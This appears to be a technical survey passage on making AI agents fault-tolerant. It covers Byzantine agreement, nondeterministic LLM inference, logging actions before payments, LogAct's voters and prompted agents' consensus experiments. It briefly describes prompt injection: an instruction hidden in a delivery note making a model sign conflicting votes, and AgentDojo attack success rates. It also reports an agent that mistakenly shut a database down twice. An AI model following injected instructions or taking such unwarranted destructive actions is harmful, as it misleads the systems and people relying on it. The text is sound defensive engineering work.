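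With k = 1, the shop would run its refund program on two processors and use three more for storage. When the program reaches a decision, each program processor uses a Byzantine agreement protocol to send a write request to all three storage processors. The protocol ensures that the non-faulty storage processors all receive the same request, even if the sender is faulty. Each storage processor then waits for a fixed time, long enough for the other program processor's request to arrive.

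If the two requests are identical, the storage processors record the decision. If the requests differ or one is missing, they set a variable called "failed" to true, accept no more writes and signal both program processors to halt. A program processor halts only if at least two storage processors signal it to, so one faulty storage processor cannot shut down the program. To read the record, a reader queries all three storage processors and uses the value that at least two return.

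On day 45, one program processor might request "approve" and the other "refuse". The storage processors record neither request, which turns the value failure into a halt. Because they cannot tell which request was wrong, the correct processor stops along with the faulty one. Schneider suggests running diagnostic tests on the halted processors and returning those that pass to service. This is reasonable for broken hardware, but an AI model that misjudged one unusual request might pass any general test.

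The method works only if message delays have a known limit, the program processors' clocks agree, receivers can identify senders, and the two program processors do not make the same error. If both read the misprinted refund policy, both request "approve" and the storage processors record it. Schneider assumes that programs on different processors fail independently, which is more plausible for hardware defects than for errors in a shared program or file.

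The two groups contain 3k + 2 processors in total, although the paper gives the sum as 3k + 1. Because a fail-stop processor stops when it fails, a service that must keep running also needs spares. To keep N processors working through k failures, it needs N + k fail-stop processors. These can share one set of storage processors if the storage processors are fast enough, for a total of (N + k)(k + 1) + (2k + 1) processors. With majority voting, the service needs N(2k + 1) processors.

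For k = 1, the fail-stop design needs 2N + 5 processors and voting needs 3N. A service that needs only one working processor would therefore use seven with the fail-stop design and three with voting, but from N = 6 the fail-stop design needs fewer. Its total grows more slowly with N because detecting an error takes only k + 1 copies, while correcting it by vote takes 2k + 1. However, voting needs no time to switch to a spare, and it runs the agreement protocol once for each input instead of once for each access to storage.

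### Translations between failure classes

Schneider's method changes the machine on which a program runs, whereas the method Neiger and Toueg published in 1990 changes the algorithm. A designer writes an algorithm that is correct when processes fail only by crashing. A mechanical translation then replaces each round of messages with several rounds, so that the resulting algorithm tolerates more severe failures. For synchronous systems, Neiger and Toueg gave translations from crash failures to general omission failures, and from general omission failures to Byzantine failures.

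For example, the translation from crash to omission failures uses two rounds for each original round and needs n ≥ 2f + 1. In the first round, every copy sends its message to all the others. In the second, every copy forwards everything it received. A copy then halts if fewer than n − f copies, counting itself, have forwarded its message back to it, or if it has heard from fewer than n − f copies in the second round.

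If C loses some of its outgoing messages but does not have to halt, at least n − f copies forwarded its message, and every other copy still running heard from at least n − f copies. Those two groups overlap because n is greater than 2f, so every running copy has received C's message, either directly or through another copy. If C does halt, some copies may have its last message while others don't, as can also happen when a copy crashes halfway through sending. In both cases, C looks to the other copies like a component that can only crash.

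Making Byzantine failures look like crashes takes more layers. *Improving the Fault Tolerance of Algorithms* (Köser, 2000) describes three, following a textbook by Attiya and Welch. The lowest layer uses echoes to ensure that a faulty process sends either the same message to everyone or no message. The middle layer makes the remaining failures look like omissions, and the top layer makes omissions look like crashes.

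The middle layer matters most for AI components, because it is the only one that checks what a message contains. Each receiver uses the program that the sender should be running, and the messages that the sender could have received, to work out what the sender could correctly send next. It discards anything else. A faulty process can still act as if it missed some messages, because a correct process that had missed them would behave the same way, but receivers discard its other wrong messages. The echoes take two rounds and the top layer takes two, so each original round becomes roughly four. The system needs 3f + 1 processes.

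Bazzi and Neiger (1993), in *Simplifying Fault-Tolerance*, investigated how few correct processes and how few additional rounds such translations can require. For failures to send or receive messages and for Byzantine failures, they found series of translations that trade one requirement against the other, so a designer can save rounds by tolerating fewer faulty processes. They also proved that no translation can improve on theirs in one respect without getting worse in the other. For failures to send only, the existing translations were already the best possible.

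A protocol can tolerate more faulty processes when some of them only lose messages. *Optimal Consensus in the Presence of Overlapping Faults and Total Omission*, by Loss, Shi and Stern, revisits a protocol that tolerates t Byzantine processes, s that fail to send and r that fail to receive, provided that 2t + r + s < n. Six copies could therefore tolerate two Byzantine copies, or one Byzantine copy and three that only lose messages, if each of those three loses them in only one direction.

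### Trusted hardware and non-equivocation

A small trusted device inside each component can partly limit how the component fails. Delporte-Gallet, Fauconnier and Freiling (2006) describe security modules, such as smartcards, that limit an adversary to causing message loss and crashes. The module runs the protocol and encrypts and authenticates its messages, so a dishonest host can only pass them on, drop them or destroy the module. Researchers have used such modules to reduce fair exchange, in which two parties swap items so that neither can cheat the other, to an agreement problem with omission failures.

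*Transforming Asynchronous Systems with Crash-Stop Failures and Failure Detectors to the General Omission Model* (Delporte-Gallet, Fauconnier and colleagues, 2007) then turns those omissions into apparent crashes. The system is asynchronous, so a module cannot assume that a late message is lost. It accepts a message only after a three-message handshake with the sender, which succeeds only if both can send and receive. A module that can send but not receive is therefore cut off completely, as if it had crashed. Each module also relays every message to all the others, so two modules without a working direct connection can communicate through a third. The result covers problems whose requirements concern only the correct processes.

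Such devices can also help provide non-equivocation and transferable authentication, which is proof of a message's sender that a receiver can pass on to others. Together, these two properties lower the number of replicas needed from 3f + 1 to 2f + 1, a result that *RECIPE* (Giantsidi, Giortamis and colleagues, 2025) attributes to Clement and colleagues (2012).

Neither signatures nor non-equivocation is enough alone. Aguilera, Ben-David and colleagues, in their summary of known results, list 3f + 1 as the number of copies needed in asynchronous systems with only one of these properties. Suppose one of three copies, C, is faulty. With signatures alone, C can still send A and B conflicting votes, and the proof that it did so may arrive too late. Non-equivocation alone does not stop C from misreporting what others sent. If A has voted for X and its message to B is delayed, C can tell B that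 A voted for Y, and B cannot check. When the system has both properties, C can neither send conflicting votes nor fake A's vote.

Using fewer processes weakens the guarantee about what they decide. The version of the problem that 2f + 1 processes can solve requires the decision to be some process's proposal only when no process is faulty. A stronger version requires that if all correct processes propose the same value, they decide on that value. Aguilera, Ben-David and colleagues list 3f + 1 processes for this version, even with both properties. If A and B propose "refuse" while C proposes "approve", the weaker version allows all three copies to settle on "approve". This is harmless when the copies only have to choose an order for customers' requests, since either order will do, but dangerous when they are deciding on the refund itself.

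uBFT enforces non-equivocation with shared memory in which each replica has registers that only it can write and everyone can read. Suppose that C, as leader, signs "X first" for A and "Y first" for B. Each of the two receivers copies its message into its own register and then reads the other's register. Whichever of them writes second will find the other's copy there. It then has two conflicting orders with C's signature and delivers neither, so at most one of the orders takes effect.

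This memory is the trusted part, and the design assumes that it fails only by crashing. It holds less than one mebibyte of data and supports only reads, writes and access control. Aguilera and colleagues replicate it on 2f + 1 memory nodes, where f here is the number that may crash. When the network is fast and all replicas respond, uBFT doesn't use the memory and can process a request in about 10 microseconds. That is at least 50 times faster than MinBFT, an earlier system with 2f + 1 replicas that relies on a protected area of the processor.

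Giantsidi and colleagues place much more inside the trusted part. Their system, Recipe, runs an unmodified crash-tolerant protocol inside a trusted execution environment, an isolated area of the processor that even the machine's operating system cannot alter. Before a replica joins, a separate service checks that it is running the right program and only then gives it the cryptographic keys. Each message carries a sequence number so an attacker cannot replay old messages. The team converted four crash-tolerant protocols this way and measured up to 24 times the throughput of an implementation of PBFT, a classic Byzantine protocol with 3f + 1 replicas. Recipe also uses faster networking, so using fewer replicas explains only part of the gain.

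The two designs require different amounts of trust. Recipe assumes that the processor's isolation holds and that the checking service and the protocol's code are correct. Aguilera and colleagues object to environments that can run arbitrary programs, because the complexity of those environments gives attackers more opportunities. Even perfect isolation can establish only which program is running. A refund agent that runs unaltered inside a protected processor will still approve the return on day 45 if its model misreads the policy.

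### Checking messages against the sender's program

The middle layer of the translations relied on receivers that have the sender's program. In 2008, Ho, van Renesse and colleagues built a practical system, Nysiad, on this idea. It assigns each node a group of other nodes as guards, with at least 3f + 1 guards if up to f of them may be faulty. The guards agree on the order of the node's inputs, and each runs its own copy of the node's program on them. Other nodes accept a message from the node only if enough guards confirm that the program would have sent it.

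A node under guard can therefore only follow its program or produce no output. It also can't ignore inputs selectively, because the guards also have those inputs. The team applied Nysiad to a routing protocol and to a protocol for distributing data to many receivers, both of which originally tolerated only crashes. However, several machines must repeat every node's work. The program must also be deterministic, since otherwise the guards' copies could disagree with a correct node.

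Zamfir, Calancea and colleagues (2022), in *Validating Labelled State Transition and Message Production Systems*, analyse what such checks can achieve in general. They call a message valid if some run of the system, with every component following its rules, could have produced it. One of their examples is a component that receives a number and sends out its double. If the only initial message is 2, every valid message is a power of two. No run can produce 6, although it looks acceptable because it is even. A component is a validator if its checks on incoming messages accept only valid ones.

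Zamfir and colleagues' main theorem is that, in a system made up of validators, Byzantine components can affect the honest validators in exactly the same ways as components that only equivocate. Validators reject every message that no run could produce, so the only faulty behavior that can affect them is sending messages that are individually valid but do not belong to the same run. The researchers describe a component that does this as behaving as if it were running several copies of the protocol at once. They checked all of their results with the proof assistant Coq.

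The theorem leaves designers with only equivocation to handle, which they can do with echo broadcast or trusted hardware. However, it assumes that receivers can recognise valid messages. Zamfir and colleagues show that no general procedure can decide whether a message is valid, so designers have to limit themselves to protocols whose messages can be checked.

Language models pose a different difficulty because most could answer almost any refund request with either "approve" or "refuse". If the system's rules allow whatever the model may produce, both replies are valid in this theory and B's approval on day 45 passes the check. The theorem still holds, but the wrong approval counts as normal behaviour. To exclude it, the designer would have to write the 30-day rule into the conditions for accepting a message.

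### Bus guardians

Hardware can also enforce timing. The time-triggered architecture, a design for the electronics of cars and aircraft, gives every node a fixed slot in which it may transmit. On a shared cable, or bus, a faulty node that transmits all the time would drown out the others. A bus guardian prevents this by connecting the node to the cable only during the node's own slot. The guardian is a separate circuit, and it replaces the faulty node's interference with silence. It needs the schedule and a reliable clock, but it does not have to interpret the messages.

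A node may also transmit at the edge of its slot. If its message is slightly early, receivers whose clocks run fast accept it, while those whose clocks run slow reject it. This timing failure has the same effect as equivocation, because the correct nodes disagree about whether a valid message arrived even though the node sent them all the same signal.

In 2003, Ademaj, Sivencrona and colleagues tested how well guardians contain such faults in two network layouts. They injected faults into one node, partly with software and partly by exposing its chip to heavy-ion radiation. In the bus layout, each node has its own guardian next to it. Some faults, including ones with marginal timing, still spread from the faulty node to correct nodes. In the star layout, all messages pass through a central guardian at the hub, which contained the faults that had spread in the bus layout.

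The guardian's location helps explain the difference. A guardian beside the node may share its power supply or clock, so one fault affects both. It may also let a marginal signal through unchanged. A central guardian is physically separate and can block or reshape such a signal before any receiver sees it. But all the nodes depend on the hub, so the star layout needs a second hub in case the first fails.

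The shop's voter already limits the refund agents in a similar way with its ten-second deadline. If it also accepts only one reply from each copy per request, a copy stuck in a loop that sends hundreds of approvals has no more influence than a copy that sends only one.

### What receivers must be able to check

The table compares the methods. In each case, the failures that remain are those that the receivers' check cannot detect.

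| Method | What the check covers | What a faulty component can still do | Cost | What the method trusts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Echo broadcast | Whether all receivers got the same message | Send one wrong value to everyone, or stay silent | 3f + 1 copies and an extra round | The identification of senders |
| Schneider's fail-stop processor | Whether k + 1 runs of a program give the same result | Halt the program | 3k + 2 processors | Clocks, limits on delay and the identification of senders |
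| Translation from crash to omission failures | Whether enough copies received a message | Halt | 2f + 1 copies and two rounds for each original round | Limits on delay |
| uBFT's shared memory | Whether a sender signed two conflicting messages | Propose one order, or stay silent | 2f + 1 replicas and the memory nodes | The memory and the signatures |
| Nysiad's guards | Whether the program would have sent the message | Halt | 3f + 1 guards for each node | A deterministic program |
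| Bus guardian | Whether the node is transmitting in its slot | Send wrong content on time | One guardian for each node or hub | The guardian and its clock |

All of these methods also trust a limit on the number of simultaneous failures, which a protocol cannot enforce itself.

Checks of timing, order, identity and consistency work for AI agents as they do for any other component, because they don't depend on how the agent produced its message. But ordinary code has to carry out these checks. If B's language model writes its own echoes and has unrestricted use of B's signing key, an instruction hidden in a delivery note could make it echo a decision it never received or sign two conflicting votes. If a small program outside the model's control sends the echoes and holds the key, the same instruction can change only the decision that B submits.

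Checks of content are harder to transfer to AI agents. Schneider's storage processors, Nysiad's guards and the middle layer of the translations all need a known deterministic program to determine which output is correct, or at least possible. A language model with random sampling is not deterministic, so two runs may produce different outputs even if both are acceptable.

When a program can check the answer, as with the 30-day rule, the shop can discard any approval that fails, which turns B's value failure into an omission. An approval based on a false return date would still pass. No program exists to check the choice of remedy for the scratched table. The protocol can ensure that a copy proposes a single remedy, on time and under its own name, but a bad proposal that meets those conditions will reach the other copies unchanged.

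## Can an agent be replicated if its outputs are not repeatable?

Designers can replicate an agent whose outputs vary, but they cannot expect the copies to stay identical. State machine replication requires a deterministic program, and a refund agent is not deterministic if it approves a request in one run and refuses it in another.

A designer can make the model repeat its outputs exactly, run it once and copy the recorded output to the other replicas, or let the outputs differ and compare their meanings. These methods protect against different failures. An agent that may crash in the middle of a payment also needs to record what it is about to do before doing it.

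### Why the same prompt gives different outputs

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the serving software picks one at random according to those probabilities. This random choice is the obvious source of variation in outputs. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the software always picks the most probable token, so in theory the same prompt should always give the same text.

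In practice, a model's outputs are often not repeatable because of rounding. Computers do the model's arithmetic with floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. Adding 4 to 1000 gives 1004, which it rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 gives 1000 again. If it first adds 4 and 4 and then adds the 8 to 1000, it gets 1008, which it rounds to 1010.

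The order of the additions changes with the load on the server. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the numerical routines on its graphics processor (GPU), called kernels, divide the work differently for different batch sizes. If a request is alone in its batch, two parts of the GPU may each add up half of its numbers and then add the two sums. If four requests arrive together, each part may instead add up all the numbers for one request at a time. The probabilities for a customer's refund request can therefore shift slightly depending on how many other requests the server is handling. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a slight shift can change which one is more probable.

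This explanation comes from *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025 by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. The lab showed that a GPU gives identical results when it repeats the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times. This is evidence against the explanation many engineers had given, that outputs vary because parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order. The lab also showed that a server given exactly the same set of requests returns the same outputs. But no user controls the other users' requests, so each user sees outputs that vary.

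The lab then asked a model with 235 billion parameters to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens per answer. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All the answers were the same for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City", which is also correct. After the lab installed batch-invariant kernels, which add each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

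A voter can't simply compare full texts. No text appeared more than 78 times in 1,000, so fewer than 8% of all pairs match completely. Two correct copies would therefore appear to disagree more than nine times out of ten.

Small differences grow because the model continues from whatever it has already written. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time, ran them again in varying batches, and compared the outputs. The outputs usually matched for hundreds of tokens, and some matched for all 512, but after the first difference most pairs differed again almost immediately. A refund agent that writes out its reasoning before deciding could reach different decisions in two runs that began with the same words.

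Agents' outputs also vary because agents read the outside world through tools. Two copies that look up the same order a second apart may find different records if the warehouse updates it in between, and even a perfectly repeatable model can give different answers to different inputs. Replicas that must produce identical outputs therefore need the same tool results as well as the same customer requests.

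### What exact repetition costs

Batch-invariant kernels are slower because they can't use whichever way of dividing the work is fastest for each batch. In Thinking Machines Lab's own test, generating 1,000 short texts took 26 seconds with standard software, 55 with the first deterministic version and 42 with an improved one. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a faster version for SGLang, a widely used program for serving models. Its average slowdown was about 34%, and LMSYS recommends the deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

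LMSYS also made random sampling repeatable. Its software computes the random numbers from a seed the user supplies with each request, so the same input and seed give the same text even above temperature zero. Sampling therefore doesn't prevent exact replication if every copy uses the same seed and the arithmetic is also repeatable.

Gond and colleagues object that batch-invariant kernels slow down every request in a batch, even if only one needs to be repeatable. With 11 requests in progress, SGLang's output fell from 931 to 415 tokens per second when one of them had to be repeatable. Their system, LLM-42, generates text at full speed, then checks it by running the tokens through the model again in groups of a fixed size, so that the additions always happen in the same order. If a token differs, the system discards everything from that token on and continues from the corrected text. In the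 same test, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second. When every request needed to be repeatable, it recomputed at most 11% of tokens.

*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found larger losses on three large models, where batch-invariant kernels reduced throughput by up to 74%. CoRun keeps the standard kernels but fixes the batch size. It processes each prompt alone, then fills empty places in the batch with dummy tokens while generating answers. Its throughput was 15% to 324% higher than with batch-invariant kernels. The method works best on a busy server, because dummy tokens waste most of the computation when few requests are active. A small shop that runs its own model would often have few active requests, so checking afterwards, as LLM-42 does, would suit it better.

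Zhao and colleagues tested repeatability on 32 prompts per model, with at most eight tokens of output, while the Feynman texts first differed at the 103rd token. The test is more sensitive than its length suggests because it also required the tokens' probabilities to match exactly, and rounding differences would normally change those probabilities before they changed a word. For longer outputs, the claim of repeatability depends on the team's proof and the assumptions it makes about the kernels.

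The guarantee holds only if the hardware, the software, the model's weights and the way the model is divided among GPUs all stay the same. Copies on identical machines with identical software can therefore match exactly, but they also share any design flaw in either. Using different equipment for each copy avoids some of these common-mode failures, but the copies may then produce different texts even when none of them is faulty. A shop that uses a model over the internet usually can't choose between these arrangements, because the provider decides which machines and software to run.

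### What exact repetition detects

If outputs repeat exactly, a difference between copies is evidence of a fault. Suppose the shop's three copies are set up to run the same model with the same seed and inputs, and C's reply differs from A's and B's. Rounding and sampling can't explain the difference. C may have a defective GPU, a damaged model file, an outdated software version or an altered prompt. The voter can reject C's reply, and an engineer knows which machine to inspect.

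Repeatable inference also makes some of the older protocols usable again. Nysiad's guards and Schneider's fail-stop processor both rerun a program to find out what a correct component would have sent. If inputs are also recorded, the guards can do this for a language model, but they must run the whole model each time, which takes far more computation than rerunning a routing protocol.

None of this helps with the model's own mistakes. If the model misreads the policy and approves a return on day 45, all three copies approve it, and the voter releases the money. The second and third approvals add no evidence that the decision is right, because correct machines would have repeated the first reply, right or wrong. Comparing the replies shows only whether the machines ran the model properly, so the shop needs another way to check the model's judgement.

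### Running the model once

If the shop only wants to survive crashes, it doesn't have to make the model repeatable. Copy A can run the model once and write the output to a log that the other copies also hold. The replicated command is then "the model returned 'approve' for this request", and applying it is deterministic. B and C reach the same state as A without calling the model. If A crashes, B continues from A's logged outputs instead of generating new ones.

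This arrangement runs the model once per decision instead of three times. It requires no special kernels and works with a model that someone else hosts. The log should also contain the results of the agent's tool calls, since a later lookup might return something different.

The copies that store the output don't check it, though. If A's model wrongly approves the return on day 45, B and C store the approval. They would also store an output corrupted by a defective GPU, an error that exact repetition would expose. The shop could combine the methods by recording A's output first and then having B repeat the computation with deterministic software, which requires a second run. This would catch the GPU's error but not the model's misreading of the policy.

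### Comparing outputs by meaning

Copies can also run independently and vote, with their answers grouped by meaning instead of exact wording. The two versions of Feynman's birthplace would then count as the same answer. This method works across different hardware and even different models, so it can catch mistakes that the copies don't share. But the shop needs a rule for deciding when two outputs mean the same thing, and that rule can be wrong.

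*LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, 2026) compares only the properties of outputs that later steps use. It writes π(y) for the list of these properties in an output y, and treats y and y′ as equivalent if π(y) = π(y′). The designer sets the list before the run, and a separate check decides whether the result may take effect. For a program that a coding agent has written, the list might include its behaviour in tests, the files it changes and any new dependencies. For a refund, it might contain the order number, the decision and the amount. If the designer forgets the currency, the voter will treat 100 dollars and 100 euros as the same refund.

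*Replicating Belief, Not Bits* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes a more ambitious scheme called Epistemic State Replication. Each replica holds an evidence log and a set of beliefs. The log records observations and events, and an ordinary agreement protocol keeps it identical on every replica. The beliefs are summaries, plans and conclusions that the replica's model draws from the evidence, and their wording may differ between replicas. Two replicas are compatible if the distance between the meanings of their states is less than a threshold ε.

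He and Yu relate this distance to actions, since two agents can reason differently and still do the same thing. A designer may require that the replicas choose equivalent permitted actions, agree on which safety-critical actions are permitted, or have sets of permitted actions that differ by no more than a fixed amount. The verifier that determines the meaning might be a set of fixed rules, a program that extracts particular fields, a trained classifier, a numerical measure of text similarity, or a person. He and Yu count the verifier's errors as faults, because it can accept an unsafe action or reject a safe one.

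A threshold can also produce conflicting majorities. Suppose that A, B and C propose refunds of 100, 104 and 108 euros, and the voter treats amounts less than five euros apart as equal. B's proposal matches A's and C's, but theirs don't match each other. B's one honest vote can then complete a majority for 100 euros and another for 108. The usual proof that two quorums can't reach conflicting decisions no longer applies, because it assumes that a correct replica supports only one of them. Sorting amounts into fixed classes restores that assumption but may separate nearly equal amounts. If the voter rounds to the nearest ten, 104 becomes 100 and 106 becomes 110. As with the scratched table, the shop can avoid both problems by having the copies vote on a single copy's proposal.

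If a language model compares the outputs, its verdicts can vary too, so two replicas that count the same votes might disagree about whether a majority exists. One solution is to compare the outputs once and record the verdict in the log, but all the replicas then depend on that verdict.

He and Yu prove that replicas' beliefs stay close together if each shared update shrinks the expected distance between two replicas' beliefs to at most a fraction γ of what it was, plus an average error of at most δ. In the long run, the expected distance is then at most δ/(1 − γ), which is 0.2 if γ is 0.9 and δ is 0.02. But a shared update isn't guaranteed to bring the beliefs of language-model replicas closer together. He and Yu call this assumption strong and expect it to hold only with a restricted vocabulary, stable references to evidence and explicit rules for resolving contradictions. The theorem also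 limits only how far apart the beliefs are, so all the replicas could still settle near the same false belief.

### A crash after a payment

So far, the copies have only had to produce decisions. An agent that also acts on the world can crash between taking an action and recording it. Suppose a lamp worth 80 euros arrives broken, and the shop's policy allows either a refund or a replacement. Copy A handles the complaint alone. Its model chooses a refund, A sends the payment order, and the payment service transfers the money. A then crashes before recording any of this.

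The shop restarts A, which finds an open complaint without a decision and calls the model again. This time the model's answer is a replacement, so A orders a new lamp from the warehouse, and the customer ends up with both the money and the lamp.

A deterministic program would have chosen the refund again, and the payment service might have recognised the repeated order. Here the payment service and the warehouse each receive only one order, and neither can detect the duplication because the agent's two attempts look like unrelated actions.

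The shop can prevent this with a log on other machines and a unique request number:

1. The model chooses a refund. Ordinary code around the model assigns it the number 7301 and writes the intention to the log: "7301, refund 80 euros for the lamp".
2. When the log confirms that it has stored the entry, the code sends the payment order with the number 7301.
3. The payment service checks whether it has already handled 7301. If not, it transfers the money and stores the number with the result as a single step, so that a crash of its own can't separate the two.
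4. The code writes the result to the log: "7301, paid".

After a restart, the code reads the log before it calls the model. If it finds an intention without a result, it sends the same order again with the same number, without calling the model for a new decision. The table shows what happens at each point where A might crash.

| Moment of the crash | Entries in the log | Money sent? | What the restarted copy does |
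|---|---|---|---|
| Before the log stores the intention | None | No | Calls the model again, and may safely choose a replacement |
| After logging, before sending the order | Intention | No | Sends order 7301, and the service pays |
| After the payment, before recording it | Intention | Yes | Sends order 7301, and the service returns the earlier result without paying again |
| After recording the result | Intention and result | Yes | Takes no further action on the payment |

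The log is the same in the two middle rows, so the restarted copy can't determine from it whether the customer has the money, but sending order 7301 is right in both cases. The logged intention keeps the agent from switching to a replacement, and the service uses the request number to avoid paying twice. The number must be in the log before the first attempt, because if the restarted copy generated a new one, the service would treat the second order as a new payment. The service must also store old numbers for as long as the shop might retry.

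Some outside services accept no request numbers and offer no way to look up past orders. If A sends a payment order to such a service and crashes before recording the result, the shop can't tell from its own records whether the payment went through. More logging wouldn't help, because an entry written before sending the order would exist whether or not the money moved, and A crashed before it could write one afterward. If the shop sends the order again, it may pay twice, and if it doesn't, the customer may get nothing. It has to choose the less harmful risk or hold the case until it learns the outcome from a bank statement or the customer.

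A lookup function helps, but even if it finds no such payment, the first order may still be on its way. The shop has to cancel that order, or wait until it can no longer arrive, before sending another.

### Agents built on a shared log

*LogAct* (Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues, 2026), a design from Meta, builds a whole agent around this kind of log. The paper explains why the usual recovery methods don't work for agents without changes. State machine replication assumes that each replica has its own complete copy of the state, but an agent changes databases and services outside itself. Restoring an earlier snapshot fails too, because it can't undo those outside changes. Existing workflow systems record unpredictable results and replay them after a crash. However, they require the developer to define the steps in advance and say how to undo each one, while an agent chooses its next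 step as it goes.

LogAct gives each agent its own log and divides the agent's work among four kinds of program. A driver calls the model and writes the proposed action to the log as an intention. Voters read the intention and write their votes. A decider counts the votes and writes either "commit" or "abort". An executor carries out committed actions and records the results. Access rules limit the kinds of entry each program may write. The executor can't write votes, for example, because it runs code written by the model, and that code could do almost anything. Balakrishnan and colleagues assume that the log is durable and that the drivers, voters and deciders fail only by crashing.

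The design replicates the log but doesn't run several copies of the agent side by side. Its developers consider 3f + 1 copies too expensive and see no sound basis for assuming any particular limit on how many would misbehave.

If the driver seems to have failed, a new driver restores the old driver's state by reading the model's earlier outputs from the log, without calling the model again. But the old driver may only have been slow, and two active drivers could propose different actions for the same case. The new driver therefore writes a log entry that puts it in charge. Every program ignores any intention the old driver logs after that entry, such as an intention at number 10 when the entry is number 9.

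A new executor doesn't repeat the last action, because repeating it could do harm. It reports the restart in the log, and the driver passes the report to the model. The model then proposes ways to inspect the outside world and complete or undo the interrupted action, and the voters must approve each proposal too. An old executor that is still running could also cause an action to happen twice, so the new one must either cut off its access to outside services or use services that tolerate duplicate requests. This approach can handle actions that have no written recovery procedure, but it depends on the model's judgement when an action may be half finished. Balakrishnan and colleagues don't firmly guarantee that it will restore a clean state.

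The researchers tested recovery on an agent that had to compute checksums, short codes for verifying files, for about 2,000 folders. In one run the agent had written very slow code, and they stopped it after 1,184 folders. A recovery agent spent 31 seconds reading the log, checking the output file and writing better code, then finished the remaining 816 folders in 0.36 seconds. The speed came from the better code, so it doesn't measure how fast the system recovers from a crash. This was also a single run, on a task where repeating a step is harmless because computing a checksum twice changes nothing. The experiment shows that an agent can work out from a log where to resume, but it doesn't test the case of the interrupted payment.

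Keeping the log took little storage or time. A simple 30-second programming task produced about 80 kilobytes of entries, 70 of which were the agent's standing instructions. The model's computation took up most of the 30 seconds.

LogAct records each action before carrying it out, so voters can stop it. Balakrishnan and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which some of the material an agent reads contains an attacker's instructions. With an older model and no voters, 48.2% of attacks succeeded, and the agent completed 81.4% of its tasks when there was no attack. A voter with fixed rules reduced successful attacks to 1.4% but also blocked many legitimate actions, so the agent completed only 49.5% of tasks. Adding a second voter, a language model that could overrule the first one's rejections, raised task completion to 78.4% without increasing successful attacks. The average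 task took 12.2 seconds instead of 6.7.

These results probably overstate the protection that voters would give in new situations. The team had a language model write the rules after examining the older model's runs on the benchmark, so the rules were fitted to the attacks they had to stop. A newer model without voters resisted every attack and completed 91.8% of tasks, although it may have seen the benchmark in training. The attacks that still succeeded against the older model involved no action in the outside world, so the voters had nothing to block.

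A voter can also approve an action that becomes wrong before the executor carries it out. If 100 euros remain in the refund budget, a voter may approve a refund of 80, but another program may spend 50 before the refund is paid. Balakrishnan and colleagues therefore advise voters to judge the action's own logic. The voter should approve "refund 80 euros if the budget still allows it" only if the payment code checks the budget and deducts the money in one step.

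Replaying an agent's log also restores its mistakes. In an example from He and Yu, an agent wrongly concludes from a network fault that a database has crashed, and shuts the database down. Operators restore the database, but the agent still has the false conclusion in its memory, so it shuts the database down again. Their scheme records which evidence and earlier beliefs each belief depends on. When someone identifies a false belief, the scheme removes it and everything derived from it, then tries to re-establish any conclusions that also had other support.

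In a simulation with five replicas managing 100 services, this cleanup reduced follow-up errors per fault from 6.4 to 0.15. The figures come from one recorded run, which He and Yu say does not validate the method. The cleanup also relies on an accurate record of why the agent held each belief. If the record doesn't show that a false belief influenced a conclusion, the conclusion stays in memory and can cause the same error again.

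## Can language-model agents run an agreement protocol themselves?

Small language models often fail to agree when a prompt simply tells them to, even if every agent is honest and every message arrives. Stronger models do better on simple tasks, but researchers have rarely tested them alongside faulty agents. Agents agree far more reliably when ordinary code handles the steps that need no judgement, such as discarding extreme values and counting votes.

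### Prompted agents and coded protocols

Suppose the shop wants several copies of its agent to agree on a goodwill credit of 0 to 50 euros for a late delivery. It could put the whole task in a prompt: "Discuss the amount with the other agents, and stop when you all agree." Each model then determines what to send, how to respond to the other proposals and when to stop. If a model miscounts the votes, or changes its answer after the others have stopped, the protocol fails.

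Alternatively, a program around each model could ask it only for an amount, send that amount to the other copies and calculate the result from all the amounts by a fixed rule. If the program is correct, the classical proofs cover every step after the model answers, because they hold for any inputs.

In most experiments, code delivers the messages, but each model reads the other agents' proposals and chooses its own next one. In a classical protocol, a fixed rule determines each agent's next proposal, and the proof that the agents will agree depends on that rule.

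### Agreeing on a number by prompt

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each agent a random starting number between 0 and 50 and no reason to prefer any particular number. In every round, each agent sent all the others a proposal with a short justification, then voted to stop or continue. A run ended when two-thirds of the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. It counted as valid consensus only if all honest agents held the same number and at least one honest agent had started with it.

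The team ran 600 simulations without faulty agents, using two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, in groups of 4, 8 and 16. Only 41.6% ended in valid consensus. The larger model succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and the smaller one in 15.8%. Success also fell as groups grew, from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with sixteen. Most failures were timeouts, in which the groups didn't reach agreement in time (a loss of liveness). Groups rarely settled on an invalid number.

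A few lines of code would have solved every one of these runs. If each copy sends its starting number to the others and all of them adopt the smallest, they agree on a valid number after one round. The agents were not given this rule. They were told to look at what most agents were proposing and to propose a value that would help the group agree. When all the starting numbers differ, there is no majority to join, and the agents have to break the tie in the same way without having arranged how. The experiment therefore tests whether agents can find a common rule and keep to it, rather than whether they can carry out a protocol they are given.

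Warning in the prompt that malicious agents might be present also lowered the larger model's success rate, from 75.4% when the prompt didn't mention them to 59.1%. Runs with the warning took about twice as long to converge, although every agent was honest.

In a second experiment, Berdoz and colleagues added between one and four faulty agents to eight honest ones and ran each combination 25 times. Even one faulty agent sharply reduced the success rate, again mainly through timeouts. These faulty agents were weaker than the Byzantine components of classical theory because they could not send different messages to different agents, suppress messages or impersonate other agents. All honest agents therefore saw the same list of proposals and could have agreed at once by applying any shared fixed rule to it.

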